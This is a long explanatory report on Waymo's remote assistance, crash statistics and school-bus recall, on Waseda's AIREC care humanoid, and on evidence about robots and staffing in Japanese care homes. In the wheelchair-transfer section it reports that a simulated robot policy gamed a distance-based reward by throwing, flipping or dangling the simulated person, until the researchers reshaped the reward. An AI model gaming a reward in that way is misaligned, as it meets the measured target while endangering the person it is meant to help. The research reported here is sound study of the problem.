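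The requests arrived in bursts, on top of those from other cities, and this was probably more of a problem than the total amount of work. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had required 30 seconds of someone's time, that would come to 58 hours, or 50 minutes each for 70 people. A car that waits at a junction also blocks the ones behind it. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is difficult to sort out if remote staff deal with each car separately.

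Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But Waymo mainly responded by changing the software, giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This means fewer requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check in the conditions Waymo had introduced it for.

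### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) travelled without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. The cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

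The benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers crash on surface streets (not motorways) in the same areas and period. Waymo logs every mile its cars drive, but nobody does this for human drivers, so their crashes and mileage have to come from broader statistics. An error in either would change the percentages, but only an enormous error could account for the whole 82% reduction.

The result for serious crashes is less certain because there are so few of them. Waymo's previous update, *From the road* (2026), reported a 94% reduction over 220 million miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the difference as 45 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 48 for human drivers. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from 82% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

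In an earlier journal study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The reduction for pedestrians is encouraging for older people, who often travel on foot and are easily injured.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also measures the cars and the remote staff together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone. It counts only crashes, which leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one.

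### School buses: from the first report to the recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing red lights, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, then used cameras on its buses to find 19 similar cases there. Waymo has software meant to flag its cars' bad driving automatically, but outsiders brought this problem to public attention.

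In a letter on 5 November, Waymo assured the district that it was updating the software. Five of the 19 cases happened after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The company finished a set of updates by 17 November and told NHTSA on 10 December that it was recalling 3,067 cars. Such a recall consists of a software update and a formal record of the defect, so the cars don't have to go to a workshop. The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 by late January, when the NTSB began its own investigation. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school.

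Waymo's chief safety officer replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can repeat across 3,000 cars.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case after the recall that involved remote staff. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed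 the bus.

Markey's office asked whether the person had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the person was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference when the bus is stopped with its lights flashing.

The office also asked why the car followed bad advice that it could have rejected, and this question is harder to dismiss. A collision check would have found nothing wrong, because the lane was clear. The car needed to stop only because of what the lights and stop arms meant, and a person had just told the software that no signals were active. The car's ability to reject advice therefore protects people well against a path that leads into a cyclist, but poorly against a false answer about what something means. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer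 that lets a car pass a bus, though this would mean more work for its staff.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars might count as Level 2 during the few tens of seconds when they ask for help. That classification doesn't fit how the work is organised, because remote staff can't brake and don't watch for hazards. But he is right that a person can decisively influence the driving without touching a pedal, as the remote worker's answer in Austin showed.

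### Older passengers who no longer drive

A Level 2 car cannot help people who have given up driving, because it needs a driver who can react within a second or two. Driverless services are more promising, especially in rural Japan, where buses are infrequent and many older people depend on a car to reach a shop or clinic. Japan's first Level 4 passenger service opened in May 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, with small carts that follow a fixed route of about two kilometres at up to 12 km/h. At that speed, a cart can stop within about three metres even with gentle braking, which makes passengers less likely to fall. However, passengers must be able to get to the route to use the service.

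A taxi that comes to the door would be more useful, but Waymo's safety record comes from five large American urban areas and does not show how its cars would cope with snow or narrow mountain roads. Poor mobile coverage would also be a bigger problem in the countryside. Pulling over when the connection fails is reasonable in a city, where another taxi is nearby, but on a mountain road in winter it could leave a frail passenger waiting in the cold for a long time.

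Passengers also lose the help a taxi driver gives without being asked, such as offering an arm at the kerb, folding a walking frame or fastening a seat belt. A driver may notice that a regular customer is confused or unwell, or has asked to go to the wrong clinic. Remote staff can talk to a passenger and call an ambulance, but they can't physically help someone who falls on the way from the car to the front door.

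Driverless taxis are therefore best for older people who can walk and use a phone but no longer see or react well enough to drive. Others would need an attendant on board. Attendants wouldn't need a driving licence, so a town could recruit more widely, including among fit retirees, but it would still need one attendant per vehicle.

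## AIREC: a humanoid robot that turns a person in bed

AIREC is a humanoid research robot from Waseda University in Tokyo, designed for care that involves touching people. One of its tasks is turning someone in bed, which care staff do to prevent bedsores and to change nappies. In a demonstration reported in Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025), the robot put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder, then rolled him onto his side. The man was a researcher, whereas a care home resident may be frail, frightened or unable to follow instructions. AIREC weighs 150 kg and moves on a wheeled base. It doesn't have to balance on two legs, but it can still tip over.

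### A nappy change by 2030

The Japanese government funds AIREC through Moonshot, a research programme with goals for 2050. Shigeki Sugano, a Waseda professor, led the project from 2020. His original plan, *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*, was to build, by 2030, a robot that could cook, help people walk and wash them in bed, with trials in homes and care facilities. In February 2025 he told Reuters that AIREC would be ready for care and medical facilities around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).

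Sugano's project has since ended. In May 2026, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) chose a successor led by his Waseda colleague Tetsuya Ogata, one of three large projects selected from 11 applications, according to JST (2026). The call for proposals capped funding for each at 3 billion yen over five years. The Cabinet Office's 2030 milestone for the new project is changing a nappy, including turning the person, wiping them and dressing them. This research target is narrower than Sugano's plan and doesn't set a date for selling the robot to care homes. The price may also change, because Ogata's team plans a more powerful body.

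### The force needed to turn someone

A person lying on their back is in a stable position. To tip a rigid board of weight $W$ onto one long edge, a carer has to lift the opposite edge with a force of

$$F = \frac{W}{2}$$

For a board weighing 50 kg, that is about 245 newtons (N), the force needed to hold up a 25 kg sack. But a body bends, so a carer can turn it in stages. Pushing a bent knee sideways turns the hips first, then the shoulders.

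AIREC's researchers designed a knee-first sequence because the order of movements affects the force needed, according to the project's final report, *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット*. For a rough estimate, suppose a 50 kg person is 40 cm wide, carries half their weight in the hips and legs, and neither helps nor resists. Turning that half takes a moment of about 49 newton metres (245 N acting 20 cm from the edge). If the knee is 45 cm above the mattress, a sideways push of about 109 N there is enough to start the turn. The upper half then needs about 122 N at the near shoulder.

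Carrying someone is much harder. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre in front of the robot would require about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. They seem to assume that each arm bears the whole weight. If the arms shared it equally, each shoulder would still need about 245 newton metres, which is more than the motors are rated for. The robot can carry at most about 35 kg, less than almost any adult weighs.

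### From finding the body to noticing pain

The robot first has to work out how the person is lying. A University of Tokyo group fitted it with fisheye and depth cameras, because a robot leaning over a bed is too close for an ordinary camera to capture the whole body. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's processors, software estimates the person's posture and size in three dimensions, then calculates a path for the hands based on recordings of skilled carers. Loose clothing makes joints harder to locate and a duvet hides them, so somebody would probably have to pull the duvet back before the robot started.

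The robot next chooses where to press. To turn someone, it uses the knee and the shoulder. To help someone sit up, it steadies the legs with its right hand and slides its left hand between the neck and the mattress until it supports the upper back. The cameras can't see a hand under someone's back, so the robot has to rely on sensors in its arm joints, which measure torque, or turning force. These sensors can detect that something is pushing against the arm, but not that a fingertip is digging into the skin.

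The robot must then press hard enough to move the person while still giving way a little. AIREC's arms behave like springs, and software can change their stiffness, a method called impedance control. Moving the hand 1 cm takes a push of 3 N in the soft setting and 8 N in the stiff one. Soft arms are better for sliding a hand under a neck, but they would sag under the weight of a torso.

If the person's body resists the movement, the sensors register a higher torque, but the cause could be a heavy leg, a stiff joint, fear or pain. Pushing harder is reasonable only if the leg is simply heavy.

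AIREC relies mainly on conversation to detect pain. Shogo Okada's group at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology built a dialogue system that processes what the person says and uses the robot's sensors to judge whether the robot is preparing, lifting or finishing. It identified the stage correctly 90% of the time, though the data came from only six sitting-up movements. Two raters judged 88% to 95% of its replies appropriate, depending on the stage. The final report does not include how many complaints of pain the system recognised, which would be a more useful figure for safety. Many people with advanced dementia can't describe their pain. Researchers in a separate Moonshot project are looking for signs of discomfort in the body's signals, according to JST's *Moonshot Goal 3*.

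### Learning from two minutes of examples

Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, taught the robot to raise a mannequin from lying to sitting. An operator wearing motion sensors teleoperated the robot's arms three times at each of three bed heights. The training set was these nine 13-second recordings, about two minutes in total. Generalist AI's 270,000-hour robot dataset is about eight million times as long.

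The neural network takes in a camera image, the joint angles and the torques, and has learned to predict what all three will be a twentieth of a second later. The robot then moves its joints to the predicted angles, and the cycle repeats. The researchers added a mechanism that changes how the network combines signals from the joints, which helps the network distinguish reaching from lifting.

The robot succeeded in all 30 trials at the bed heights it had practised and in 27 of 30 at other heights. Without the added mechanism it failed all 60, often because it hit the mannequin's head. This is impressive for so little data, but the mannequin weighed only 8 kg and never moved by itself. The test also required the torque at the robot's wrist to stay below 1 newton metre while it reached and to exceed that while it lifted. There was no upper limit during the lift, so a trial could count as a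 success even if the robot pressed hard enough to hurt someone.

Idei, Miyake and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots*, trained a single network on two tasks, sitting a mannequin up and wiping the body with a towel. Blurred images made the network's predictions worse, but much less so when it also had signals from the robot's joints. Learning to move the mannequin made it slightly worse at wiping. The researchers tested the network only in simulation, so these results concern its predictions and not what the robot would do to a person.

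The University of Tokyo group had the robot turn several kinds of mannequin onto their sides, and then healthy adults. *Moonshot goal3, AIREC*, the project's website, reports success across various body types but gives no success rate. The researchers also visited a care home and compared their planned path with the way older residents were turned there, but the robot did not turn the residents.

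None of these systems is a VLA. Idei's network is generative because it predicts images and movements, but it doesn't use language. The project has used language models for other jobs, such as discussing with a person which carton to take from a fridge. Ogata's new project plans to add robot foundation models, which are large models trained on many tasks, and this may bring AIREC's design closer to that of Gemini Robotics. For now, when AIREC presses on a person, it either uses a small network trained for that movement or follows a path calculated from a model of the body.

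### The wheelchair transfer

In November 2026, Miller and colleagues reported that AIREC had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help during the movement. They believe no humanoid had done this before. The robot learned the task by reinforcement learning in simulation, practising in 2,048 virtual bedrooms at once. Training it to a good standard took about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

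Rewarding the right behaviour was difficult. When the researchers rewarded a comparison system mainly for getting the person closer to the wheelchair, it learned to do so in ways that would kill someone. In five training runs on the longer route, it carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles once, threw them into the air twice, flipped them over once and transferred them acceptably once.

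The researchers therefore gave the robot a rough path for the body to follow and multiplied the reward for following it by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d-0.3)/k}}$$

Here $d$ is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands and forearms and the parts of the person's body they should support, and $k$ sets how sharply the reward falls off. At 30 cm the robot gets half the reward, and well beyond that it gets almost none, so it can no longer get a high reward by throwing the person. With this change and others, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

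The researchers also had the simulator push the person's chest at random with 300 to 500 N, to imitate spasms. The robot learned to hold the person more tightly against its body. That makes a fall less likely but could bruise someone or make it harder for them to breathe.

The real demonstration was more modest than the simulation. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg, and according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), a Chinese press report, its wrists and knees were loosely tied to make it easier to handle. The robot replayed a movement recorded in simulation and did not adjust to how the mannequin moved. Some attempts failed, and the paper gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that the robot's body can perform the movement, but not that it could do so safely with a person who coughs, grabs the bed rail or tries to stand up.

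### Why contact care is harder to make safe than factory work

A care robot has to press on the person it is supposed to protect, so it can't treat any strong contact with a person as a fault and stop, as a factory robot can. If its force limit is too low, it can't turn anyone, but a limit high enough for a heavy resident may be too high to be safe for a frail one.

The area of contact matters as much as the force, because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 122 N from a palm of 100 square centimetres produces about 12 kilopascals. The same push from a fingertip of 2 square centimetres produces 610 kilopascals, fifty times as much. A hand or sheet that drags thin skin sideways can also tear it, even when the pressure is low.

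Little is known about how much force is safe for older bodies. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, lists limits for steady pressing on each part of the body, including 210 N for the back and shoulders and 140 N for the chest. These limits come from pain tests on healthy adults. The 122 N push on the shoulder would be within the limit, but designers can't use these limits to predict when a rib weakened by osteoporosis will break. Nerve damage can also prevent a person from feeling the pain that would warn of an injury.

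The project's researchers concluded that existing standards do not adequately cover contact care or older users. One group developed a sensor, intended for older people's arms, to measure compression, sideways force and tissue hardness, but the group has tested only the measuring principle. Setting force limits for frail people would require such measurements from many of them, and it would be unethical to find the limits by increasing the force until someone is injured.

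Stopping is also a hazard. If AIREC loses power while someone is half lifted, its arms could go limp and drop the person, or lock and leave them hanging awkwardly, with their weight on a few patches of skin, until a carer freed them. Lowering the person slowly would be best, but the motors or software needed to do so may have failed. The problem already exists in the laboratory, where AIREC halts automatically if its load shifts so far that the robot might tip over. Miller and colleagues had to adapt the planned movement to avoid triggering this halt. With a real person, someone able to both stop the robot and take over the lift would have to stand by.

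The robot's weight and stiffness make any mistake worse. A 2025 progress report on Sugano's project states that rigid, heavy robots cannot fundamentally solve the safety problem of helping people in daily life. The project therefore developed a softer body with hydraulic joints and flexible skin. The hydraulic upper body has lifted 30 kg, and its designers think it could lift more than 80 kg, but they have not combined all the parts in one robot. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensors over the whole body essential. They also note that nothing guarantees a typical neural network won't respond to a small change in the situation with a dangerous movement.

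### Safety criteria for care robots

Another Moonshot project, led by Yasuhisa Hirata at Tohoku University, included work on judging the safety of care robots. Kohei Okabe, of Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health, set out to create evaluation standards that would give each robot "precautions for use", like the information on effects and side effects that comes with a medicine (Tohoku University's *Social implementation of a collective of coevolution AI robots*). These might warn a care home, for example, not to use a robot on residents with brittle bones.

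The comparison with medicines also shows what is missing. A leaflet can list side effects because researchers have counted them in trials. If a robot turns $n$ people without injuring any, the highest injury rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If the robot turned people 30 times without injuring anyone, its injury rate could still be as high as one in ten turns. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 turns without an injury, ideally with people as frail as the residents. Even one in 1,000 might be too high. APPSO reports that a Japanese carer lifts patients about 40 times a day, and a robot that did the same work at that injury rate would injure someone about every 25 days.

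AIREC's researchers argue that it is not enough to approve a robot once for one intended use. A resident may be weaker or more confused than the day before, so the robot would have to assess the risk on the spot and get the person's agreement each time. They also found that for some tasks the robot can't move a person and assess their condition at the same time, so a separate system in the room would have to do the assessing. This is sensible, but it adds another system that can fail. The project also drew up checklists of physical, psychological and privacy risks, and applied them to a demonstration at the 2025 Osaka Expo in which AIREC helped people put on socks. Waseda University's *We exhibited at the Osaka–Kansai Expo* (2025) puts attendance at about 15,000.

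Also at the Expo, AIREC-Basic, a simpler robot from the same project, performed about 6,000 laundry-folding movements over 12 days with a 90% success rate, a rare measurement of reliability over many repetitions. At the same failure rate, a robot that lifted people 40 times a day would fail about four times a day, and each failure could injure someone.

### RIBA, Robear and the case for a hoist

Robots could lift people long before AIREC, which improves on them in deciding how to move, not in strength. The Japanese research institute RIKEN developed RIBA, a robot with a bear's face, around 2008, and its successor RIBA-II demonstrated lifting a patient in 2011. Robear followed in 2015 and weighed 140 kg, 90 kg less than RIBA-II. Miyake and colleagues note that an American robot, RoNa, could lift patients weighing up to 227 kg.

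None of RIKEN's robots entered regular use in care homes. RIBA followed a planned path, while a carer adjusted the movement to the person's height and did important parts of the job, such as lifting the legs. A home would therefore have paid for a large, heavy machine and still needed a carer at the bedside. The robot would have spared the carer's back, as a hoist can, but saved little time.

A hoist is a simple frame or ceiling rail with a sling. It can lift a heavy adult, spreads the load over a wide piece of fabric, and can be built to hold its position when the power fails. Other aids include sliding sheets, beds that tilt, and powered suits that reduce the strain on a carer's lower back. Carers don't always use such equipment, partly because they are short of time, and fetching a hoist and fitting the sling can take longer than lifting by hand. A robot that is slow or has to come from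 another room would have the same problem.

Sugano replied that dedicated machines can do individual jobs, but that a general-purpose robot, which he compared to a smartphone, solves a different problem. Miller and colleagues add that a single robot could use the same improvements in sensing and control for many tasks, and could accompany someone away from the bed, even onto a plane. They see humanoids as one option alongside specialised devices.

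The smartphone comparison works only if the robot does most of its jobs well enough to replace separate devices, and AIREC can't yet lift an adult. A home could also use several hoists at once, while one robot can help only one person at a time. A hoist is the better choice today for moving people between bed and wheelchair. A humanoid has a stronger case in nappy changing, because a hoist can raise someone but can't wipe them, fasten the nappy or detect sore skin.

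## Robots in care homes and hospitals: effects on staff and patients

The most common robots in Japanese care homes are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. Machines that help with bathing and lifting come next, but are noticeably less common. None of these needs generative AI, but they are the best guide to how robots affect care homes because enough homes have used them for long enough for researchers to measure the effects.

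### Two studies of staffing

The economists Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston worked on both main studies. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. Of these homes, 26% had at least one robot, about 15% had monitoring devices and 8% had lifting aids, some of which the carer wears.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. A home that can't find staff may buy robots for that reason, while a well-run home may both buy robots and keep its staff. The researchers therefore used differences in regional subsidies. From 2015, some prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen, while others had not yet started. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, then

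$$\text{effect of robots} = \frac{\text{difference in staffing between prefectures}}{\text{difference in the share of homes with robots}}$$

If homes in generous prefectures were 10 percentage points more likely to have a robot and employed 2.8% more care workers, the estimated effect of having a robot would be 2.8% divided by 0.10, or 28%. The real calculation also adjusts for things like the size of the home, its residents' needs and the local job market.

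Robots increased the number of care workers by an estimated 28% and the number of nurses by an estimated 39%. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who are often part-time and have fewer benefits. Care homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 extra people, which is a large effect to attribute to a few bed sensors. One reason for caution is that the division in the formula would magnify any unrelated difference in staffing between prefectures, by ten times in the example above. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar populations and job markets, but even a small difference they missed could affect the estimate. Their simple comparison of homes with and without robots found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. The survey also counted people rather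 than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have grown.

Some findings have changed between versions of the research. An earlier analysis, presented at Stanford HAI, found little effect on overall staffing but higher turnover among regular care workers. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, reported lower monthly wages for regular nurses. The shift towards non-regular staff appears in every version, so it is the more dependable result. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Eggleston's own research centre, says the method could "confidently isolate" the effect of robots, a stronger claim than the paper itself makes.

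For the second study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and again in 2022 (*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, 2024). I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee* reports that 265 homes answered both times. The effects on staffing were much smaller. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists write that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses. Staff also left less often. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2% after homes adopted robots.

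This study also found that residents were restrained less and had fewer pressure sores in homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots. The result for restraints makes sense because homes sometimes restrain residents to stop them getting up alone and falling, and a sensor gives staff another way to prevent that. The link to pressure sores must be less direct, since a bed sensor can't turn residents over and could help only by leaving staff more time to do it. Robots that help residents move around, however, were associated with more falls.

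The second study did not use subsidies to separate cause from correlation, and Eggleston and colleagues describe its results as correlational. In the 2017 survey, homes with robots were more likely to have a human resources manager, so good management could explain both the robots and the healthier skin. The economists adjusted for the pandemic, which began between the two surveys, but it changed much about care homes.

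### Three robots in one care home

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. In *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely, he describes spending seven months in a Japanese care home, where he watched staff work first without robots and then as three were introduced: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

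The home had good reason to want help, since staff had to lift some residents eight times a day and 86% of staff complained of back pain. But Wright found that "care robots themselves required care", as quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* Staff had to fetch the robots, start them, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use, clean them and put them away. The director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work, and the home stopped using them.

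One home may not be typical, but a Dutch study found similar problems in more places. In *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, Huisman and Kort (2019) followed a small humanoid robot used for entertainment and exercise at 15 locations. Staff complaints included how long it took to start.

### Why both findings can be right

The economists mostly studied different machines from the ones Wright studied. A bed sensor stays under the mattress and needs attention only when it breaks or sounds an alarm, whereas someone has to bring Hug to the bedside for each use. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's latest national survey, from autumn 2025, shows how much this difference matters.

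| Device | Residential facilities that have it | Average price per unit | Buyers who no longer use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 250,000 yen | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 3,320,000 yen | 2.7% |
| Lifting and transfer aids | 15.8% | 570,000 yen | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 520,000 yen | 11.8% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 390,000 yen | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 420,000 yen | 12.8% |

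The last two columns also include day centres and home-care services. Nearly one in five buyers of lifting aids and of communication devices, the two categories that cover Wright's robots, has stopped using them, but almost no buyers of monitoring systems have. Price doesn't explain the difference, since bathing aids are by far the most expensive and buyers keep using them. Use of monitoring is also growing quickly, from 30.0% of residential facilities in fiscal 2022. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because only 35% of the services contacted replied, and those with technology to report may have been more likely to reply.

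The economists counted employees, while Wright observed how staff spent their time. If robots create work, homes that use them might well employ more people, so Wright's finding could explain part of the increase in staff. The economists prefer the explanation that robots attract and keep workers by making the job less exhausting. Their turnover data support this, but employee counts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

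The extra employees reduce Japan's overall staff shortage only if they would otherwise not work in care, as with some part-timers who are parents or retired, because hiring from another care home just moves the shortage there.

The ministry's survey suggests that sensors change night work more than they reduce night staffing. Among services using monitoring devices, 40% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition and 36% had made rounds less frequent, but only 3% had cut the number of night staff. Residents probably sleep better if nobody opens the door every two hours. Too many alarms can cancel out the benefit. One facility told the ministry that staff had to keep returning to residents whose sensors went off repeatedly, so it was adding cameras to let staff check on residents before going to them.

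### Fewer staff in exchange for technology

Japan normally requires one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care. Since fiscal 2024, certain private care homes have been able to apply for a lower ratio of 0.9 for every three, as a Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare summary sets out. A home with 60 such residents would need 18 full-time equivalents instead of 20. With a 40-hour week and 168 hours to cover, the average number on duty falls from

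$$\frac{20 \times 40}{168} \approx 4.8 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{18 \times 40}{168} \approx 4.3$$

before holidays and sick leave.

To qualify, a home must use several technologies together, including monitoring devices, and divide tasks sensibly among its staff. It must also give staff proper breaks, train them, check the equipment regularly, arrange for people living nearby to come in during an emergency, and keep making in-person visits to residents who need them. The ministry's draft of the rule, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, adds a trial of at least three months and a committee that includes front-line staff. In its guide for applicants, Hiroshima Prefecture tells homes to compare data from before and after the trial to confirm that care has not suffered and the workload has fallen.

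The home must keep its normal staffing ratio during the trial, so the trial tests the technology with a full staff and does not show what happens once there are fewer staff. A three-month trial in one home is also too small to detect a change in rare accidents. If a home usually has two serious falls a quarter, a third fall could easily be due to chance.

The care company SOMPO Care proposed lower staffing to a government deregulation group in December 2021, according to the Cabinet Office. An operator has a financial interest in employing fewer people, though it may also be struggling to find them. The government then ran trials in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the ministry drew on them when it wrote the rule. The ministry still planned to check the effects on residents' safety, quality of care and staff workload after the rule took effect.

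By mid-January 2026 only 27 homes, about 0.4% of those eligible, had registered for the lower staffing ratio. Among eligible homes that had not registered but answered the ministry's survey, 39% said that using several technologies together was difficult and 38% did not intend to run with fewer staff. Eight homes using the rule reported an average of 1.3 hours of overtime per worker a month, compared with 4.7 hours in facilities that claim the government's technology supplement. This is encouraging, but eight homes that chose to take part are unlikely to be representative of the other 6,000 or so. One home had introduced eight-hour night shifts alongside its 16-hour ones. The change gave staff a chance to nap, but the home found it hard to draw up a rota with so few people.

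The risk is clearest at night. Under a related rule, some rehabilitation facilities may have an average of 1.6 people on duty at night instead of two, if every resident has a sensor and all night staff carry intercoms (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare). At least one person must always be present. Over a ten-hour night, this could mean two people for six hours and one person for four. If a resident falls during those four hours, the sensor alerts the carer immediately, but it can't help lift the resident or watch everyone else.

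*公平な介護保険を* (2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, reports that several expert witnesses discussing a wider reform in parliament in June 2026 warned that loosening staffing rules too readily could add to the burden on staff. The government also plans to relax staffing rules in sparsely populated areas, such as those with fewer than five people aged 75 or over per square kilometre, according to 日本時事新聞's *過疎地の介護「特定地域」基準案、75歳以上が1平方キロ5人未満など 市町村が訪問介護を委託する新事業も 厚労省* (2026). This plan responds to a shortage of workers and does not depend on whether a home has sensors.

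The finance ministry's advisory council wants to go further by reducing the payments that reward homes for having more staff and easing the conditions for receiving them. 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議* (2026) reports the council's view, published on 20 November, that surveys have found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or wages. The council blames these payments, because a home that uses technology to manage with fewer staff can lose them. This explanation is plausible, but surveys would also find no link if the technology didn't save much work. The council may also favour cuts because it advises a ministry whose job is to limit spending.

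The higher level of the technology supplement pays care homes 100 units per resident a month, roughly 1,000 yen, and the lower level pays a tenth of that. In August 2025, 2.7% of eligible services claimed the higher level and 22.1% the lower. Many of those on the lower level said they could not provide sensors for every resident. A sensor costs 250,000 yen on average, which the higher supplement alone would take about 21 years to cover, though subsidies and saved labour would shorten this. 福祉新聞 reports that an association of care operators has asked for an intermediate level.

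### Humanoids and hospital robots on trial

Generative AI is only now reaching care homes, and there is much less evidence for it than for bed sensors. In October 2026 the Japanese start-up donut robotics announced that Charm Care, which runs more than 100 private care homes, would invest 300 million yen in it. According to the press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), one of the homes has been trying out a humanoid robot called cinnamon since July. A vision-language model lets the robot describe what it sees. The start-up also intends to control the robot with a vision-language-action model, but acknowledges that such models are at an early stage.

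The robot can already patrol, and the companies next want it to answer nurse calls by going to the resident and helping with the request. Staff still answer the calls and provide the care. The companies report that residents responded positively, but they give no figures for time saved, calls handled or accidents.

Patrolling is a weak reason to buy a humanoid when a much cheaper sensor can watch a bed all night. Answering nurse calls is a more promising use, because a robot could pick up a dropped remote control or find out whether the call is urgent. But many residents call because they need the toilet, and a robot that can't lift them would have to fetch a carer anyway. If the robot responds before a carer does, someone who has fallen may wait longer for help. The robot is about 170 cm tall and walks on two legs, so it could fall on residents, who are much less able than factory workers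 to step aside.

An Italian hospital is using a 1.2-metre-tall robot called Alter-Ego. It can stand in for a doctor who is working elsewhere, bring a patient a bottle of water or guide someone to treatment, according to an AFP report, Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). When it stands in for a doctor, a person makes the medical judgements, so the robot doesn't need generative AI for them. Fetching water requires more independence, but a mistake is usually easy to correct unless the patient isn't allowed to drink before an operation. These task descriptions don't establish whether the robot saves staff time.

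Hospitals have used delivery robots for decades, but most can only drive from place to place, so staff have to load and unload them. The German project MuRoC aims to remove that step. Müller reports in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten* that the Fraunhofer institute IPA, the company Pi4_robotics and the Charité hospital in Berlin are adding an arm, sensors and object-recognition software to an existing robot, Workerbot9. The robot is meant to check by camera whether a room is short of gloves or dressings, then open the storeroom cupboard and fetch them. Between deliveries, it might read stories to patients. Object recognition does not require generative AI, but talking freely with patients probably would.

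Nurses spend about 15% of their working time on logistics, according to Fraunhofer IPA. That is 72 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If the robot took over half of this work, each nurse would gain 36 minutes, minus any time spent helping the robot. The team has interviewed nurses and observed wards on nine occasions to find out which functions would be useful. This is a sensible start, given how much work Wright's robots created, but the project has not yet measured any time saved.

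### What older people and care workers want

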